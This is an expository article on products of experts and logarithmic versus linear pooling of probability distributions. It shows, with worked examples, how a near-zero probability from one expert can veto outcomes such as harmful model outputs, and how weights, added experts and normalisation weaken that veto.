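# Products of experts and the veto in multiplicative combination

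## What does it mean to multiply models together?

A product of experts is a probability model that combines several others by multiplying the probabilities they give each possible outcome, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed it as a machine learning technique in 1999, in *Products of Experts*. Statisticians had already been pooling forecasts in nearly the same way for years, and the same arithmetic appears in bargaining theory and in methods for steering the text that a language model writes.

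Multiplication gives each model a kind of veto. If one model gives an outcome a value at or near zero, the product is also at or near zero, and high values from the others may not be enough to raise it. Averaging does not give models this veto. The veto could be useful for safety, because one model that detects harm might block a harmful output to which all the others give high values. The combined models are called experts, though they need not have any particular expertise.

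### Mixture, product and logarithmic pool

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers sum to one. A weather model that assigns 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to no rain defines a distribution over two outcomes. A language model defines a distribution over many thousands of tokens, the words and word pieces it produces one at a time. For continuous quantities, such as height, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

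Suppose there are $K$ experts, and write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that expert $k$ gives to outcome $x$. A mixture is the weighted average of those probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(x)$$

The weights $w_k$ are never negative and sum to one. Statisticians call this mixture the linear pool, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes it as the most frequently used pooling method in fields as different as meteorology and medical diagnosis. To draw an outcome from the mixture, one picks an expert at random according to the weights and samples from that expert. Any outcome that a single expert makes likely is therefore fairly likely under the mixture. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, calls this a "soft union".

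A product of experts multiplies where the mixture adds:

$$p_{\text{prod}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x),\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x')$$

Multiplying probabilities makes them smaller, so the raw products no longer sum to one. The normalising constant $Z$ is the total of these products, and dividing each product by $Z$ makes them sum to one again. Because every product is divided by the same number, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the probabilities can change a great deal.

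*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a slow but correct way to sample from a product. Every expert generates an outcome independently. If all the outcomes match, that outcome is kept, and otherwise the experts start again. When the outcomes are discrete, the normalizing constant $Z$ is the probability that one such attempt succeeds. $Z$ is small when the experts' distributions overlap little, because their outcomes then seldom match.

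The logarithmic pool sits between the other two rules. It raises each expert's probability to the power of a weight before multiplying:

$$p_{\text{log}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)^{w_k}$$

The weights again sum to one, and $Z$ is now the total of these weighted products. The result is a rescaled weighted geometric mean. For continuous quantities, the rule works only if $Z$ is finite. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues note in *Bayesian Analysis* that people usually assume this without proof, and give a short proof for any finite number of densities.

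A plain product uses the logarithmic pool's formula with every exponent equal to one, and the two give different results when the experts agree. If two experts both give an outcome a probability of 0.1, the mixture and the logarithmic pool both return 0.1. The plain product returns about 0.012, because multiplying the two low numbers amounts to counting them as separate pieces of evidence.

### One example under all three rules

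Suppose two experts assign probabilities to a harmful outcome and to a single harmless outcome that covers everything else. Expert A gives the harmful outcome a probability of 0.001, and Expert B gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the three rules give the following results.

| Rule | Harmful, before rescaling | Harmless, before rescaling | Total | Final probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.2505 | 0.7495 | 1 | about 25% |
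| Logarithmic pool | 0.0224 | 0.7068 | 0.7291 | about 3% |
| Product of experts | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Expert A has little effect in the mixture. Lowering its probability from 0.001 to zero would only move the result from 25.05% to 25%, because the mixture would still include half of B's 0.5. In the lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, Hinton (2013) made the general point that a new component in a mixture can reduce the density at a point only by "stealing mixing proportion" from the others. Reducing the probability of the harmful outcome further would require giving A a larger weight, which would also apply to every other outcome.

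The product, by contrast, returns exactly A's figure. B's even split multiplies A's probabilities for both outcomes by 0.5, and rescaling cancels that factor, so an expert with no preference has no influence. B does have an effect in the logarithmic pool. The weight of one half takes the square root of A's odds, so odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1 to 32. The probability rises from a thousandth to about three hundredths, still far below the mixture's quarter.

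### Why a zero is an infinite penalty

Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. When there are only two outcomes, multiplying experts together also adds their log-odds. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses this form to combine one expert on a unit's own characteristics with others on the networks that link the units, and each source contributes one term for or against fraud. In the example above, A's log-odds of harm are about −6.9 and B's are zero. Their sum is −6.9, which corresponds to a 0.1% probability of harm. Their average is −3.45, which corresponds to the logarithmic pool's 3%.

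Hinton's lecture borrows a word from physics for the terms of this sum. The energy of an outcome under an expert is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$E_k(x)=-\log p_k(x)$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to an energy of about 0.7, 0.001 to 6.9, and one in a million to 13.8. The energy grows without limit as the probability shrinks and is infinite at zero. An outcome's total energy is the sum over all the experts, so a single infinite term makes the total infinite no matter how many experts there are.

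Because a probability cannot exceed one, an energy cannot fall below zero, so no expert can directly cancel another's penalty. The other experts can raise the energy of the alternatives, which makes the penalised outcome more probable relative to them, and this can work if the penalty is finite.

To choose only the best outcome, one can add the logs and leave out $Z$. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) does this with three experts: an existing damage model and two new ones, one of which sees a tight crop of the building. If the existing model labels a building intact because of its neighbourhood, a confident "damaged" from the tight-crop expert can overrule it. The paper's rule of thumb is that a damage level wins only if no expert gives it a very low probability. The rule fails when every level gets a very low probability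 from some expert, because the method still returns the level with the highest sum of logs.

The contrast between the rules also follows from what each optimises. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it depends on the direction of measurement. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* points out that the geometric mean has the smallest average divergence to the experts, while the mixture has the smallest average divergence in the reverse direction. In the first direction, the divergence is infinite if the combined model gives any probability to an outcome that an expert has set to zero, so the geometric mean must set that outcome to zero too. In the reverse direction, it is infinite if the combined model gives zero probability to an outcome that some expert allows, so the mixture must allow every outcome that any of its experts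 allows.

Hinton showed that the logarithmic pool's divergence from the true distribution is smaller than the weighted average of the experts' divergences by exactly $\log(1/Z)$. This gain is zero when the experts are identical, because $Z$ is then one, and it grows as the experts differ more and $Z$ shrinks. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) used this result to justify a method for solving ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. They gave a language model rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of each puzzle, treated each version as an expert, and multiplied a candidate answer's probabilities across all of them, so an answer with a low probability under even a few versions scored low overall.

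This result compares the pool with the average expert, which is a modest standard. If the true chance of harm in the worked example is 0.001, expert A is exactly right and the pool's estimate of 3% is worse.

### Hinton's experts as constraints

*Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) proposes modeling complicated data, such as images, by ruling things out. Each expert gives high probability to whatever satisfies one constraint. For sentences, one expert can ensure that the tenses agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number. A sentence with consistent tenses but a plural verb after a singular subject is ruled out because the second expert gives it a low probability. Neither expert has to model good sentences as a whole. An expert can even spread a lot of its probability over nonsense, as long as another expert gives that nonsense a very low probability.

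This is why products can be sharper than mixtures. Hinton's example was the set of all images of faces. It takes about 35 numbers to specify a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting, and under good conditions human vision settles on a narrow range for each. A mixture can't do that, because its experts must each be broad to cover the whole space together, and averaging broad distributions never produces a narrow one. In a product, each expert can narrow down a few of the 35 numbers and leave the rest open, and the experts together narrow down all of them.

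If $M$ experts are Gaussians (bell curves) with the same variance, their product is a Gaussian with $1/M$ of that variance, so 25 experts with a standard deviation of 10 give a product with a standard deviation of 2. A mixture's variance is never below the weighted average of its experts' variances. Mixing a narrow Gaussian with a broad one that has the same mean gives a variance between the two. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) therefore slightly overstates the difference when it says that a mixture's variance is always greater than that of its components.

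The product of Gaussians is always another Gaussian, so Hinton needed richer experts. In one demonstration he used 15 "unigauss" experts, each a mixture of a single Gaussian and a uniform distribution, and fitted them to points in tight clusters on a grid. The model represented each cluster as the intersection of two long, thin Gaussians, one along each axis, and five unneeded experts stayed vague. One grid position had no data, but the fitted model still generated points there, because a product excludes only what at least one expert excludes. The position's row and column were both acceptable, and no expert excluded their combination.

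The normalizing constant $Z$ makes a product hard to fit to data. Fitting requires knowing how $Z$ changes as the experts change, and $Z$ is a sum over every possible outcome, which for a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels means $2^{256}$ terms. Hinton (2000), in *Modelling High-Dimensional Data by Combining Simple Experts*, suggested that this difficulty may be why earlier work on logarithmic pools had concentrated on finding weights for ready-made experts rather than training the experts together. His 2002 paper offered a way around it called contrastive divergence. The method starts from a real data point, uses the model to reconstruct it once, and adjusts the experts to make the data more probable and the reconstruction less probable. The intractable part of the calculation cancels out, apart from one term that was small enough to ignore in Hinton's simulations.

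Training the experts together also matters for the veto, because it makes their outputs differ in regions without data, where one expert has to rule out what another allows. Many later uses skip this step. For example, the damage-assessment method uses the existing model as released and combines the three without fitting anything. Whether a ready-made expert gives low values in the right places then depends entirely on how its makers trained it.

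### Hard and soft vetoes

Hinton himself used the word "veto" in the 2013 lecture, saying that in a product model "any expert can veto any point" by giving it a density of zero, and warning that this makes overconfident experts dangerous. Other writers use the word more loosely. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, say that experts hold veto power because a low probability from a single expert makes the product's probability low. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, also use it for low density, not only for zero. Welling (2007), in *Product of experts*, compares the experts to legislators, any one of whom can pass a bill in a mixture or veto it in a product. Welling also describes each expert in a product as a soft constraint, which fits low values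 better than zeros.

A hard veto is a value of exactly zero, which no other factor can offset, while a soft veto is a value near zero, which the other factors or the rescaling can offset. Expert A's 0.001 is a soft veto. It held the product at 0.1% because B had no preference. If B gives the harmful outcome 0.999 instead of 0.5, the raw products for the harmful and harmless outcomes are both 0.000999. Their sum $Z$ is then about 0.002, and dividing by it raises the probability of harm to 50%.

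If A had given the harmful outcome zero probability, the product would have stayed at zero for any probability below one from B. If B had given that outcome a probability of exactly one, it would have vetoed the harmless outcome, making every raw product zero. $Z$ would then be zero too, and the product could not be normalized into a distribution.

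## Why choose a rule that lets each member block an outcome?

When every member of a pool has a veto, one expert that mistakenly gives an outcome zero probability rules it out for the whole pool. A mixture is simpler, and one mistaken zero does it little damage, so the veto needs a justification. Most arguments for the veto come from statistics and concern how beliefs should respond to evidence. One recent argument comes from the theory of agency and treats the experts' probabilities as preferences.

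### Where the veto begins

The mixture and the logarithmic pool belong to a single family of rules, the power means. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the family with one adjustable number, the power $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

The weights sum to one, as before. A power of 1 gives the mixture and a power of −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at $\tau = 0$, but the result approaches the weighted geometric mean as $\tau$ approaches zero, so the logarithmic pool serves as the zero case. The result approaches the minimum of the experts' probabilities for large negative powers and the maximum for large positive powers. The plain product is not in the family, because its exponents sum to more than one.

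The table below applies the family to experts A and B from the earlier example, with equal weights. B gives the harmful outcome 0.5, and A gives it either 0.001 or exactly zero.

| Power | Rule | Pooled harm if A gives 0.001 | Pooled harm if A gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.2% | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (logarithmic pool) | 3% | 0 |
| 0.1 | (no common name) | 5% | 0.07% |
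| 1 | Arithmetic mean (mixture) | 25% | 25% |
| +∞ | Maximum | 33% | 33% |

With a positive power, A's zero adds nothing to the sum, but B's term remains, so the harmful outcome keeps some probability. With a negative power, small probabilities become large numbers, and a zero makes the sum infinite. The outer exponent $1/\tau$ is also negative, so it turns the infinite sum into zero. At a power of zero, the rule multiplies the probabilities, so a single zero makes the result zero. The hard veto therefore exists at every power of zero or below, but not at positive powers. The change is gradual, though. At a power of 0.1, A's zero still limits the harmful outcome's probability to 0.07%.

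The power also determines what the pool optimises. Chan and colleagues, whose tests on text generation favoured rules with a veto, prove that each power mean minimises the weighted average of a particular divergence from the experts. The earlier results on the Kullback–Leibler divergence are two cases of this. Written out, the logarithmic pool is the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

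and the mixture is the one that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\sum_x p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{q(x)}.$$

One reason to choose the logarithmic pool is to avoid producing outcomes to which an expert assigns almost no probability, but if the main concern is missing outcomes to which an expert assigns high probability, there is reason to choose the mixture instead.

The minimum is even stricter. It minimises the largest ratio between the pool's probability for any outcome and any expert's probability for the same outcome, and that ratio never exceeds $1/Z$. In the example $Z$ is 0.501, so the pool's probability of harm is at most about twice A's, whereas the logarithmic pool's is about thirty times A's. If a strong veto were the only aim, the minimum would be the better choice. The reason to choose the logarithmic pool is how it handles evidence.

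### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose a group has pooled its estimates and then receives new evidence that everyone interprets the same way. The group can update the pooled estimate, or the experts can update their own estimates and pool them again. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods give the same result.

For example, one engineer gives a 10% chance that a pump is faulty and another gives 50%. A test comes back positive, and both engineers agree that a faulty pump is nine times as likely as a sound one to produce that result. Bayes' rule multiplies each engineer's odds by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, so the updated estimates are 50% and 90%.

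| Rule (equal weights) | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 79% | 70% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum | 64% | 83% |
| Product of experts | 50% | 90% |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the test result is applied before or after pooling. With two outcomes, it takes a weighted average of the engineers' log-odds. Because the weights sum to one, adding log 9 to each engineer's log-odds for the test also adds log 9 to the average. In the plain product each weight is one, so updating before combining counts the test result twice.

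Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite Christian Genest's theorem that any externally Bayesian rule is a logarithmic pool if it also respects unanimity, meaning that it returns the experts' shared opinion when they all agree. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, states the further condition that an outcome's pooled probability may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome, apart from the rescaling. The veto is a by-product of these conditions, because the only rule that meets them combines the experts' probabilities by multiplication.

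A zero is also permanent under such a rule, because updating multiplies probabilities by likelihoods. No later evidence can raise the outcome's probability above zero, even if the expert was wrong to exclude it.

The logarithmic pool can also be read as an average of evidence, as Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If expert $i$ sees evidence $E_i$ about an event $X$, Bayes' rule in log-odds form is

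$$\log\frac{\Pr(X\mid E_i)}{\Pr(\neg X\mid E_i)}=\log\frac{\Pr(X)}{\Pr(\neg X)}+\log\frac{\Pr(E_i\mid X)}{\Pr(E_i\mid \neg X)}.$$

The last term measures how strongly the evidence favours $X$. If the experts share a prior, averaging their log-odds leaves that prior unchanged and averages the strength of their evidence.

In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. Another expert does the same for Bed 2. Together they have searched two beds, so the monster is almost certainly under Bed 3. The logarithmic pool gives Bed 3 94.6%, while the mixture gives it 49.98%, the same as each expert alone.

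The hard veto is exactly right when evidence only eliminates possibilities. Suppose the experts share a prior, and each one assigns zero probability to some possibilities and leaves the others in their prior proportions. The logarithmic pool then assigns zero to every possibility that any expert has eliminated and keeps the prior proportions among the rest. A single observer with all the evidence would reach the same conclusion, provided that at least one possibility survives. The plain product eliminates the same possibilities but distorts the proportions among the rest. With two experts, it squares them, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1.

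Most evidence is messier than this. Pennock and Wellman describe the fully Bayesian approach, in which one decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data. It requires a joint probability distribution over everything the experts might report, which few people could supply. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart give what they call restrictive conditions under which this ideal coincides with geometric pooling.

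### What averaging preserves

The linear pool has a consistency property of its own, which statisticians call marginalisation. It gives the same result whether outcomes are merged into a broader one before or after pooling. With the logarithmic pool, the order can change the result. In the bedroom example, both experts give 50.02% to "not Bed 3", the outcome that merges Beds 1 and 2. If the beds are merged first, any rule that respects unanimity therefore returns 50.02%. If the three separate beds are pooled first, the logarithmic pool leaves only 5.4% for "not Bed 3".

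This is a practical weakness in a safety veto, because its effect depends on how someone divides the outcomes. Each expert all but excludes one bed. If Beds 1 and 2 are combined into a single category, both vetoes disappear because neither expert excludes the combined category.

Pennock and Wellman also cite Genest's results. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and marginalisation is a linear pool. No rule can satisfy unanimity, marginalisation and external Bayesianity together unless it always returns the same expert's opinion, so any other pool that satisfies unanimity must give up marginalisation or external Bayesianity.

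The logarithmic pool is modestly better than the mixture at preserving independence. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts agree that two events are independent but disagree about their probabilities. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. An equal mixture of their distributions gives a probability of 0.365 that both events happen, but if the events were independent, it would be 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.3575. Averaging has therefore created a slight dependence that is in neither expert's distribution. The logarithmic pool keeps the two events independent in cases like this, though it can lose the independence when a third event depends on both.

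The main practical attraction of the linear pool is that no expert can block an outcome, which protects the group from an expert who is confidently wrong. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Neyman notes that simple averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, because they tend to fit past data too closely, but that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

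Averaging is correct when the figures being combined are probabilities under different, equally likely readings of a question. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule gives the true probability under different assumptions about the experts. One of their examples is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Suppose a claim has a 0.3 chance of being true under one reading and 0.8 under the other, and the readings are equally likely. The chance that the claim is true is then 0.55, the average of the two. A zero for one reading would mean only that the claim is false under that reading, so it should not veto the claim.

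### Shared and independent evidence

The handbook chapter *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) reviews three main proposals, which are linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling. Multiplicative pooling takes the plain product of the experts' probabilities, giving each an exponent of one. This adds up the experts' evidence, whereas geometric (or logarithmic) pooling averages it. Which is right depends on how much of their evidence the experts share.

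Neyman shows this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip. Each sees one flip today, which comes up heads, and raises their probability of heads tomorrow from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips, but the logarithmic pool gives 2/3 in both cases.

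The plain product gives 4/5 in both cases, which is too high even for two different flips. Both flips depend on the coin's unknown bias, so they are still related after tomorrow's result is known. Raising each expert to a power of about 0.79 would give 3/4.

Tammet and colleagues give the conditions under which the plain product is exact for a yes-or-no question. Both probabilities must be calibrated, so that events given 80% happen 80% of the time, and both must start from a prior of one half. The two pieces of evidence must also be independent given the true answer. In their example, one model takes an image as input and another takes the accompanying text. If each outputs 0.8, the combined probability is 0.94.

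The condition about the prior matters for rare harms. Suppose that 10% of cases are harmful and that two detectors find no evidence either way, so both report 10%. The plain product returns about 1.2% because it includes the low prior twice. This looks like a veto, although neither detector found evidence against harm. Tammet and colleagues multiply the combined odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the prior, which restores the answer to 10% in this case.

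They also simulated pairs of sources to find the best single exponent for both. They measured the extra log loss, the penalty for giving too little probability to what happens, compared with someone who knows the true probability. The extra loss vanished at an exponent of 1 when the evidence was independent, 1/2 when both sources reported the same observation, and 2 when each source understated its evidence by half. When each source had one shared observation and one of its own, the best exponent was 0.6, but an extra loss of 0.044 bits per question remained because no fixed exponent can supply a correction that varies from case to case.

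A mismatched rule can cost more than that. The table gives the extra loss in bits per question for three of their simulated situations.

| Situation | Mixture | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources double the log-odds their evidence justifies | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

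The plain product is the best rule for independent evidence and the worst in the other two situations. The logarithmic pool is close to the best in two of the three. But these figures are weak evidence about vetoes, because each signal in the independent-evidence simulation was between 55% and 95% reliable, so neither source ever reported a probability near zero.

Tammet and colleagues also prove a result that limits the soft veto. For two equally weighted experts and two outcomes, the mixture, the logarithmic pool and the plain product always agree on which outcome is more likely. Each puts an outcome above one half exactly when the experts' two probabilities for it sum to more than one. If A gives harm a probability of 0.001 and B gives it more than 0.999, harm is the more likely outcome under all three rules. The choice of rule then matters only to someone who acts on a threshold other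 than one half or samples from the pooled distribution.

In practice, sources of evidence usually overlap in part. Roche notes that making the weights sum to one amounts to assuming the greatest possible redundancy and tends to produce cautious predictions, while giving every source a weight of one amounts to assuming independence and can produce overconfident predictions. Neyman cites a study that got good results on real forecasts by giving each of $m$ experts a weight of $2/m$, so that the weights summed to two.

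Roche prefers to learn the weights from data by minimising prediction error, which tends to set some weights to zero. That could be dangerous if an expert is meant to block rare harms. A weight of zero removes the expert's veto, even over an outcome the expert gives zero probability. If the training data contain few such harms, removing the expert may barely affect the prediction error.

### An argument from agency

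All of these arguments treat probabilities as beliefs, and a veto over beliefs can work against safety. If A and B are forecasting whether a system will cause harm, A's probability of 0.001 lowers the combined forecast and might suppress a justified warning. The same probability makes harmful outputs rarer when A and B are generating the system's outputs, but justifying the veto there requires an argument about preferences.

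*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives one reason for such a rule. It models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. A larger agent, such as a language model, can then be a pool of subagents. The welfare that subagent $i$ gets from an outcome is its log score, $\log p_i(x)$. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. Averaging the subagents' log scores and turning the result back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool.

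A subagent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes come from the pool $P$ than when they come from its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i=\sum_x P(x)\log p_i(x)-\sum_x p_i(x)\log p_i(x)>0$$

Lee and colleagues prove four main results about when this can happen:

- With only two outcomes, no logarithmic pool of two different subagents can benefit one of them without making the other worse off.
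- A linear pool of different subagents can't benefit any of them without making another worse off, however many outcomes there are.
- With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which a logarithmic pool benefits every subagent.
- Some groups are incompatible, so that every choice of positive weights makes at least one subagent worse off.

The proof of the third result constructs such a group. The subagents agree on a default outcome, and each also gives some probability to a private outcome that the others nearly exclude. The following numbers are for two subagents that each give their private outcome a probability of 10%.

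| | Default | Private outcome 1 | Private outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Mixture | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

Each subagent's expected welfare is −0.333 alone, −0.204 in the logarithmic pool and −0.561 in the mixture. The pool improves on acting alone because each subagent softly vetoes the other's private outcome. Subagent 2 gives subagent 1's private outcome a probability of only 0.001, which reduces it from 10% to about 1% in the pool, and subagent 1 does the same to subagent 2's. Both gain because the probability moves to the default, which both favour much more.

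The same numbers also reveal how much of the gain comes from sharpness. Lee and colleagues show that

$$\Delta_i=H(p_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, so a subagent can benefit only if the pool is less spread out than the subagent's own distribution. In the example the entropy falls from 0.333 to 0.120, and subtracting a divergence of 0.084 leaves a gain of 0.129. This is also why linear pools fail. A mixture's entropy is never below the weighted average of its members' entropies, so a mixture can't be sharper than all of them.

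However, a subagent can make its distribution sharper without partners. If subagent 1 always got the default outcome, its welfare would be −0.106, which is better than it gets in the pool. The theorems compare the pool with a subagent that samples alone from its own distribution, so part of the benefit of joining is less randomness. A subagent that could always choose its favourite outcome would never gain from a pool.

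The impossibility result for two outcomes also depends on sharpness. A logarithmic pool of two subagents always lies between their two probabilities, so it can't be sharper than both. The plain product can be sharper than both. For example, if two subagents give an outcome 0.7 and 0.8, their product gives it about 0.90, and both are better off by this measure. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring the exponents to sum to one, not from multiplication alone.

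Even when the members cannot all benefit, the choice of rule affects how much a cautious member loses. In the two-outcome example with experts A and B, A's expected welfare falls by about 0.20 under the logarithmic pool and by 1.72 under the mixture. B's expected welfare stays the same under both rules because B gives both outcomes the same log score. This comparison supports the logarithmic pool more directly than the theorems do, at least for someone who wants to protect A's low value for harm.

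None of the theorems involves a hard veto. When Lee and colleagues introduce the logarithmic pool, they describe how one member can block an outcome entirely by giving it zero probability. But they then assume that every distribution gives every outcome a positive probability, so the pooled probability is never zero. Without that assumption, the log score of an excluded outcome would be minus infinity, and any pool that gave the outcome some probability would make the member that excluded it infinitely worse off. The hard veto would then seem essential, but only because the welfare measure already treats a zero as infinitely bad.

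The assumption does suit language models. Their last step is usually a softmax, a function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and in exact arithmetic it gives every token a probability above zero. Unless someone adds a rule that sets certain tokens' probabilities to zero, the members of a pool of such models have only the soft veto.

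## How strong is a veto that is near zero but not zero?

The strength of a soft veto depends as much on the rest of the pool as on the vetoing expert. In most of the examples below, one expert gives harm a probability of one in a million. The combined probability of harm ranges from one in a million to 99.9%, depending on the other experts and the pooling rule.

### An upper limit for the logarithmic pool

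Let $B$ be the set of harmful outcomes, and write $p_k(B)$ for the total probability that expert $k$ gives to that set. One expert has weight $w$ and gives the set a probability of $\varepsilon$. The weights sum to one, so the pool's probability of harm is

$$P(B)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x\in B}\prod_{k}p_k(x)^{w_k}.$$

The sum adds up a weighted geometric mean for each harmful outcome. Hölder's inequality says that this total can't exceed the weighted geometric mean of the experts' own totals:

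$$\sum_{x\in B}\prod_{k}p_k(x)^{w_k}\;\le\;\prod_{k}p_k(B)^{w_k}.$$

For example, suppose two experts have equal weights. One assigns two harmful outcomes probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, and the other assigns them 0.001 and 0.009. Both totals are 0.01, so the right-hand side is 0.01. The geometric mean for each outcome is 0.003, so the left-hand side is only 0.006. *Learning Structured Outputs from Partial Labels using Forest Ensemble* (2014) proves the inequality for any number of factors. The two sides are equal when the experts divide their probability among the harmful outcomes in the same proportions.

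The vetoing expert contributes $\varepsilon^w$ to the right-hand side. Every other factor is at most one, because no probability exceeds one, so the whole right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon^w$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the limit:

$$P(B)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^{w}}{Z}$$

In the earlier example, expert A gave harm a probability of 0.001 and had a weight of one half, and $Z$ was 0.729. The limit is therefore 0.0316 / 0.729, or 4.3%. The true figure was 3%, which is lower because B gave harm a probability of 0.5, while the limit allows for a probability of 1.

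Taking logarithms shows what the weight and $Z$ each do to the veto. Write $E=-\log\varepsilon$ for the vetoing expert's energy, or penalty, on the harmful set. Then

$$-\log P(B)\;\ge\;wE-\log(1/Z).$$

An expert's weight scales down the penalty from its near-zero probability. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give an example in which one expert, with weight $w$, assigns an outcome a probability of $e^{-T}$ and the other is evenly split. The pool gives the outcome a probability of about $e^{-wT}$, which reduces the penalty from $T$ to $wT$. They are concerned with the case where the outcome happens, because the pool's log loss is then about $wT$, while the evenly split expert's is very small. To prove that a pool can learn good weights despite such losses, they have to assume that the experts are calibrated.

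The other term, $\log(1/Z)$, is subtracted from what remains of the penalty. Applying Hölder's inequality to all outcomes shows that $Z$ is at most one, so this term is never negative. It equals the gain in Hinton's result that a pool is more accurate than its average member. Disagreement between experts therefore both increases that gain and loosens the limit on harm.

*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) interprets $Z$ for the logarithmic pool in terms of how likely the experts' samples are to match. In a plain product, $Z$ is the chance that one draw from each expert produces the same outcome. For the weighted version, suppose $N$ draws are divided among the experts in proportion to their weights. When $N$ is large, the chance that every expert's draws contain the outcomes in the same proportions shrinks roughly as $Z^N$, so if $Z$ is small, the samples would almost never look alike.

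### Indifferent experts dilute the veto

Suppose one of $n$ experts gives harm a probability of $10^{-6}$, the others give harm and safety 0.5 each, and every expert has weight $1/n$. The indifferent experts' odds are one to one, so the pool's odds of harm are the vetoing expert's odds raised to the power $1/n$, or about $10^{-6/n}$.

| Experts | Logarithmic pool | Mixture | Rescaled minimum | Plain product |
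|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 25% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 6% | 40% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 20% | 45% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 33% | 47.5% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |

None of the added experts favours harm. They raise its probability in the logarithmic pool only because adding them reduces the vetoing expert's weight. Low overlap does not explain the increase, since the pool's $Z$ stays between about 0.61 and 0.78 throughout the table. The logarithmic pool still gives harm a lower probability than the mixture does, but with twenty experts the difference is no longer large enough to be much use for safety.

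A stronger veto from the same expert is a poor remedy. To bring harm back down to 0.1%, the expert would have to give it a probability of $10^{-30}$ in the pool of ten and $10^{-60}$ in the pool of twenty.

Changing the weights works better. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that equal weights are only the simplest choice. If the vetoing expert keeps a weight of one half, harm stays at 0.1% however many indifferent experts join. But that expert then also has half the total weight on questions unrelated to harm.

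Another option is to give more weight to experts with sharper distributions. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) suggests weights proportional to $2^{-H}$ for two sources, where $H$ is entropy in bits. Here the vetoing expert's entropy is almost zero and an indifferent expert's is one bit, so with two experts the weights are about 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of harm falls to 0.01%. Extending the formula to ten experts gives the vetoing expert a weight of 0.18 and a 7.5% probability of harm, compared with 20% under equal weights. However, the formula would give the same extra weight to an expert that is nearly certain of a harmful outcome.

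### Other experts can outvote it

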